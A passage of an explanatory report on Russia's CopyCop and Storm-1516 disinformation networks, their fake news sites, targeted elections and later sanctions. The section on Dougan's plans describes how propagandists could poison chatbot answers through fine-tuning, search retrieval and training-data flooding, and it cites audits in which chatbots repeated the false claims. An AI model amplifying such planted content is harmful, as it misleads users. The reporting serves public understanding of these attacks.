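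Google objected to the retest too, calling the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. It also argued that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Meta AI gave an answer of this kind about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A late warning is better than none, but many people will have stopped reading before they reach it.

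The companies had also started to correct the answers that NPR showed them. This helps anyone who asks the same question, but stories that no journalist has tested or no fact-checker has written about don't get the same attention. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that propagandists exploit these gaps in online information. Morgan Wack, whose team studied DC Weekly, similarly told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

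Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The organisation, which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, commissioned the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers examined, 128 from each model. NewsGuard had fact-checked all the stories in NPR's test, which may help explain why NPR's figure was so different. The 70% figure also includes contested claims, some of which may be true.

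New fakes benefit from the same gap for their first few days. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Russische Medienfälschungen* ("Russian media forgeries"), cites a NewsGuard case in which Google's AI summary presented a fake Le Point article as true three days after the article was published. The summary could therefore mislead people while they were still talking about the story.

### Dougan's plan for AI answers

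Dougan hoped to influence chatbots. At the Moscow round table in January 2025, he said that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The 2026 leak shows that he was thinking about how to do this.

Wannenmacher reports that NewsGuard found an undated document in which Dougan explained that a steady supply of rewritten articles would make his sites more visible in search engines. Dougan also wanted to spread pro-Russian material in the United States to make his views seem far more popular than they were. This gives the rewritten articles a purpose besides camouflage. If he meant them partly for search engines, the lack of shares on social media doesn't show that they failed.

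Dougan was considering two different methods. One was to fine-tune a model on Russian news archives. This would have changed the answers of his own model and any copies he gave away, but not those of ChatGPT or Gemini, because he had no access to them.

The other method needs no access. A chatbot that searches the web bases its answer partly on the pages it retrieves, so a propagandist only has to publish something the search will find. This can work quickly, but only if the page outranks better ones, and the effect can vanish once a fact-check appears or the company excludes the site. Published articles may also end up in the text that companies collect to train future models. That effect would last longer, although companies filter this text and a few thousand articles are a tiny part of it. Fact-checks can end up in the training text too, and Wack and other researchers found that these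 may greatly improve a model's answers.

The Pravda network, a Russian operation separate from Dougan's sites, publishes on a much larger scale. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed them at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Dougan would publish about half a million a year if he kept up his reported rate of 43,000 a month. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims about a third of the time.

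The leak proves an intent to alter chatbots, but nothing in the published accounts shows that Dougan altered a well-known one. In the 2024 audit, chatbots repeated stories from his network, but those stories had also spread through YouTube, X and dozens of other news sites. A chatbot could have picked up the Cartier story from The Nation in Nigeria, for example, rather than from DC Weekly.

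## The elections targeted and what governments did

CopyCop's operators tended to build new sites before elections, and they used some of them to publish invented stories about candidates. Most of the targets were politicians who supported Ukraine. The United States sanctioned the think tank behind the sites at the end of 2024, and the European Union sanctioned Dougan a year later, but the campaign continued.

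### Sites by country

Recorded Future has counted the sites aimed at each audience. The German figure comes from Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025) ("Voices from Moscow").

| Main audience | Sites | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before the 2024 election | 120 | Nearly all 10–12 May 2024 |
| Germany | 94 | 21 November 2024 to 5 January 2025 |
| United States, after the election | 35 | 29 January 2025 |
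| France | 142 | February to July 2025 |
| Canada | 2 | One on 2 May 2025 |

These numbers measure preparation rather than reach, since many of the sites never carried an invented story. Recorded Future also says that the network set up more than 300 sites in 2025, slightly more than its subtotals support. Those are at least 200 new sites and the 94 German ones, for a minimum of 294, and the operators had begun registering the German sites in November 2024.

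### The United States in 2024

Many of the 120 sites had names with words such as "conservative", "patriotic" or "republic". Their reworded articles followed the presidential race closely. By late May, Recorded Future found that they mentioned Donald Trump about 47 times as often as the French president, Emmanuel Macron, an earlier target. They dwelt on Joe Biden's age and verbal slips, and played down Trump's criminal conviction. The conservative American outlets that the sites copied made the same arguments.

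According to *Influence operation exposed*, a CORRECTIV investigation by Hock, Bernhard and colleagues (2025), Storm-1516 turned to the election that summer. In September the campaign produced a video in which a woman claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run in 2011 and left her in a wheelchair. The operators attributed the story to a San Francisco news outlet that did not exist. In October they spread a fabricated accusation of sexual abuse against Harris's running mate, Tim Walz.

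The Harris story is easier to connect with Dougan than the Walz story, because it used a fake local outlet of the kind he ran, and documents obtained by The Washington Post described him working against her campaign. The evidence on the Walz story points to CGE rather than to a particular site. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the U.S. Treasury said CGE had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations about a vice-presidential candidate, whom the Treasury did not name.

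In November 2024 CNN reported on a fake video about voting in Georgia. An X user called AlphaFox78, a Trump supporter with hundreds of thousands of followers, told CNN that he had earned $100 several times for posting videos and memes. The money came from Simeon Boikov, an Australian who spreads pro-Russian propaganda. Recorded Future lists paying influencers as one of CopyCop's methods. But a payment from Boikov doesn't show that Dougan was involved in a video, and the Georgia video should be attributed to Storm-1516 unless better evidence ties it to Dougan's sites.

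The campaign's videos drew millions of views, but the Treasury accused CGE only of trying to influence American voters, not of succeeding.

### France's snap election and the sites that followed

France voted on 30 June and 7 July 2024, after Macron unexpectedly called an election. Recorded Future names two sites the network used to target it, Vérité Cachée and France en Colère ("Angry France"). Vérité Cachée published the Bugatti story the day after the first round. The story attacked Olena Zelenska rather than a French candidate, but voters who already resented French aid to Ukraine could easily have held it against Macron.

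The technical link to Dougan is fairly strong. Two French sites in the Truefact group began in July 2025 as copies of Vérité Cachée and France en Colère. Another Truefact site was on a Russian server that almost certainly also hosted several of Dougan's personal projects. These links connect the 2024 sites to his later infrastructure but don't establish who wrote their stories.

The network then built far more French sites than it had used in the election. One of them, Le Quotidien Français, claimed in April 2025 that the government was planning to arrest Marine Le Pen and other right-wing politicians, citing a forged WhatsApp chat supposedly among officials at the Paris court. In July another site imitated the public broadcaster France Télévisions and claimed that France had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister.

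NewsGuard asked Dougan about 139 French-language sites that were spreading false claims about Macron. In a message quoted by Euromaidan Press, he replied, "I've never heard of those sites," and added that he had no doubt their news was accurate.

### Germany in February 2025

The operators registered the first sites of a new German network nine days after the election date was announced. Recorded Future counted 94 new sites. The Gnida Project, in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network*, reported at least 95 and guessed the true number was 100. CORRECTIV listed 102.

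The groups counted much the same network. The Gnida Project's list includes two sites, Newsmacher and Visionar Info, that Recorded Future's does not. CORRECTIV's list has 99 sites registered since 19 November and three older ones, which were probably the fake outlets that had published stories about German politics earlier in 2024.

Most of the new sites did little at first. On 7 January 2025 the network published 443 articles on 74 of them, rewritten from sources including Der Spiegel, the Marxist newspaper Junge Welt and outlets close to the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The sites gave the AfD and its leader, Alice Weidel, a lot of favourable coverage. The network also made careless mistakes. All the rewritten articles appeared to have been published at 9 a.m. GMT, and nearly all the sites lacked the legal notice that German law requires.

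Researchers have matched several invented stories with particular sites:

- Presseneu claimed in December 2024 that Germany would bring in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. It cited two African news sites, both of which had run the claim as paid content. One of them, The South African, had received about €620.
- NRTV claimed in January that Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor and a leading Green, had helped Ukrainians steal 50 paintings from a Berlin gallery.
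- Zeitgeschenen, whose operators had misspelled its own name, accused the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, of meeting a gigolo on trips to Africa.
- Andere Meinung ("Another Opinion") carried a deepfake that accused Marcus Faber, a member of parliament who strongly supported Ukraine, of being a Russian agent.

The Faber story attracted little attention, perhaps because it came out the day before the governing coalition collapsed. The Kenyan story attracted more. Alina Lipp, a pro-Russian influencer with more than 180,000 Telegram subscribers, shared it on the day it appeared.

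Other false claims have a known link only to Storm-1516, including claims that officials in Leipzig had left the AfD off the ballot and that somebody in Hamburg had destroyed votes for the party. The Moscow Times' *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference* (2025), which carried reporting by the news agency AFP, attributes both to Storm-1516 but does not mention any of Dougan's sites.

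Hock and colleagues wrote only that the network behind the American sites "may also be responsible" for the German ones. The methods were very similar, with random names and addresses in the registrations and the same source articles reworded across many sites. Dougan told Reuters, in *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025), that he had no link to the German sites and took no money from Russian intelligence. He told CORRECTIV that the Russian government was "a bunch of idiot bureaucrats who never get anything done". The leaked payment records undermine his general denial, but they predate the German sites.

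### Did the stories change votes?

None of these investigations found that the stories had changed votes. Ten days before the German election, Recorded Future judged that Russian operations had "very likely not meaningfully altered voter behavior". It assessed five Russian operations together and based its judgment on low engagement, not on surveys or voting data. CopyCop may have done better than the others. Darren Linvill of Clemson told CORRECTIV that the engagement on some of Storm-1516's stories was "just astounding".

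The AfD came second with its best-ever result, but voters had many other reasons to choose the party, so the result doesn't show that the fake sites helped. Spahn (2025), in *Die russische Propaganda wirkt* ("Russian propaganda is working"), is more pessimistic than Recorded Future and describes large-scale use of forgeries to influence the election.

### Moldova, Armenia and Canada

Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the network attacked the pro-European president, Maia Sandu. In May, a fake site that Recorded Future attributes to CopyCop published an article under the name of a real Romanian journalist, Radu Dumitrescu. The article claimed that the mayor of the capital, Chișinău, had accused Sandu of embezzling American aid for energy projects, and it invented a quotation from the mayor.

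A second attack came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that presents itself as a human-rights group. In July it published a supposed investigation claiming that Sandu's party was preparing to rig the vote. According to Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari in *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed Russia's best-known troll factory, founded the organisation in 2021. One of the foundation's contributors linked to a French translation on a Truefact site, so Dougan's network helped to distribute the foundation's story. Recorded Future reported no audience figures for either story.

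The network began targeting Armenia's 2026 parliamentary election more than a year in advance. Its stories in spring and summer 2025 aimed to damage Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan and his ties with France. One accused him of buying a villa in Marseille with French aid money. Another, on a site imitating Armenia's Green Party, claimed that a French company was planning to bury nuclear waste in a national park. That story cited "French media reports" but linked to Courrier France 24, one of CopyCop's own sites.

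The Canadian effort concerned a possible referendum on Alberta's independence rather than an election. A site called Alberta Separatist posed as a grassroots independence movement and had its own TikTok account and YouTube channel, which few CopyCop sites had. Recorded Future thinks the network likely ran the site, but it is less sure of this than it is about most of the others.

### The German state elections of 2026

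Hock reports that Storm-1516 also tried to stir up voters before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. He names no stories or sites from these campaigns, so it is unclear whether they were connected to Dougan's own work.

A different Russian operation, Matryoshka, targeted several German state elections in the same year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, examined 269 Matryoshka posts and found that they recycled stories, contained basic production errors and apparently reached few people directly. The posts are not evidence about Dougan or Storm-1516.

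### American sanctions on the think tank

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on CGE and its director, Valery Korovin. It said that CGE had directed and subsidised deepfakes about American candidates, and had used AI to produce disinformation for at least 100 fake news sites, with GRU direction and money. It listed both under Executive Order 13848, which covers foreign interference in American elections. The formal notice from OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, also lists CGE under measures against cyberattacks and Russian government activities, because the GRU owned or controlled it or because it acted for the GRU. The notice gives Korovin's leadership of CGE as a second ground for listing him.

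The sanctions block any property that CGE and Korovin have in the United States and bar Americans from providing them with money, goods or services.

Neither document names Dougan, although the Treasury's description of the websites and the AI server closely matches what reporters had written about him. The Treasury didn't explain the omission, but his American citizenship may have been one reason, since the order targets foreign interference. He could still say that no government had formally accused him, until the EU did so a year later.

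### Britain, Germany and the EU act within a week

Britain sanctioned CGE and its founder, Alexander Dugin, under its Russia sanctions regime on 9 December 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The UK Government's *New UK action against foreign information warfare* (2025) accuses CGE of funding and directing networks that undermine support for Ukraine, and of coordinating support for Storm-1516. The government gave harm to Ukraine as its reason, not interference in a British election. Dougan does not appear in the paper or in its May 2026 update.

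Three days later Germany summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergey Nechayev. The government said it could now state definitively that Russia had tried to influence the February election through Storm-1516, and that a GRU-supported Moscow think tank had helped spread the material. It also blamed the GRU for a cyberattack on German air traffic control. A foreign ministry spokesman said Germany had "absolutely solid proof" but could not reveal it without discussing intelligence work. The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd".

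Summoning an ambassador is a protest that imposes no penalty, but Germany also promised to support new EU sanctions on individuals. In January, EU countries were to begin monitoring Russian diplomats' travel across the EU's internal borders.

The EU sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025, accusing him in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) of operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516. The legal ground is that he helped Russia threaten democracy, stability or security through "information manipulation and interference". According to The Moscow Times' *EU Sanctions Target Russia’s ‘Shadow Fleet’ Backers and Disinformation Network* (2025), the sanctions freeze any assets he has in the EU and bar EU citizens and companies from doing business with him. Euromaidan Press describes him as the first American the EU has sanctioned for running influence operations.

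The Council's published reasons gave little evidence for its conclusion. It wrote that Dougan "is publicly accused" of taking part in these operations and that reports suggested he received Russian support and direction. The hacked files, released eleven months later, contain much stronger evidence that CGE financed him.

### Sanctions and free speech

The same EU decision covers both GRU officers accused of cyberattacks and commentators such as Jacques Baud, a former Swiss army colonel. The Council called Baud a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda and said he had accused Ukraine of orchestrating its own invasion. It cited his appearances on television and radio, not forgery or impersonation. One could object that the EU is punishing an opinion when it freezes a person's assets over such remarks without a criminal trial.

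The reply in the decision is that the EU sanctions people for supporting Russian government actions that threaten other countries, not for holding a view. This is persuasive in Dougan's case because the Council accused him of running sites that imitated real media and spread fabricated stories. The sites also hid who was behind them, so readers could not judge the opinions as his. The argument is less persuasive for someone who argues Russia's case under their own name.

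### Seized domains and surviving sites

In September 2024, the United States seized 32 domains belonging to Doppelganger, a different Russian network best known for cloning the websites of real newspapers. Doppelganger's operators usually tried to restore their sites within hours or days. Recorded Future describes takedowns and seizures of Doppelganger's sites but doesn't mention any of CopyCop's sites being taken down or seized.

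Several CopyCop sites, including GB Geopolitics, went offline after Recorded Future's first report in May 2024. The operators may have abandoned these sites once researchers identified them. From March 2025, the operators placed copies of some French sites at the addresses of others so that the content would stay online if one address went down.

Hosting companies could have closed more of the sites. When CORRECTIV asked three of them about the German network, Hostinger said it was investigating and Namecheap didn't reply. Sim Networks, a German company, said it could deal with such enquiries only with a court order or a prosecutor's instruction.

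### After the sanctions

The operators registered the 35 new American sites four weeks after the Treasury's announcement and put them on a server owned by Akamai, an American company. American firms cannot legally provide services to CGE, but such a ban is hard to enforce when the customer hides his identity.

False stories also continued to draw views. In November 2025, Storm-1516 used a fake copy of the New York Post's gossip page to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse for $29 million. That story received 19.8 million views, nearly half of the 43 million that NewsGuard counted for the campaign's five false claims that month.

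The EU's ban does not seem to have isolated Dougan either. About two months later, he began working on the Czech sites that Voxpot described, and the Czech Republic is an EU country. Whether that work broke the sanctions depends on its terms.

Two other Russian outlets, Euromore and Golos, stopped their regular operations after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025. By May 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026), two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, had taken over their work, and Britain sanctioned those as well.
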